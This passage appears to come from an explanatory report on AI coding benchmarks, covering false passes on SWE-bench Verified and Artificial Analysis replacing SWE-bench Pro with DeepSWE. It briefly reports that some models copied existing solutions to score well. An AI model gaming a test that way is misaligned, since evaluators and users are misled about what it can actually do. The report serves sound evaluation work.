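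Better tests can also change how systems rank. Zhu and colleagues report that other researchers added tests to SWE-bench Verified and found false passes on 5.2% of its tasks, and that the corrections changed 24% of the top 50 positions. An appendix to the paper gives 40.9% for Verified and 24.4% for Lite, but these figures are probably reversed, because *AI Agent Benchmarks Are Broken*, a talk by co-author Kang (2025), also gives 24% for Verified.

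Replacing a whole benchmark can change the top of a ranking. In June 2026 Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, replaced SWE-bench Pro in its coding index with a newer test, DeepSWE, because some models had copied existing solutions. According to The Decoder, Codex with GPT-5.5 rose from 65 to 76 points in the index and overtook Claude Code with Opus 4.8, which had 73. Codex had scored only 31 on SWE-bench Pro, compared with 64 to 84 on the other tests in the index. But the two benchmarks contain different tasks, so the new order may partly reflect different skills rather than the removal of copied solutions.
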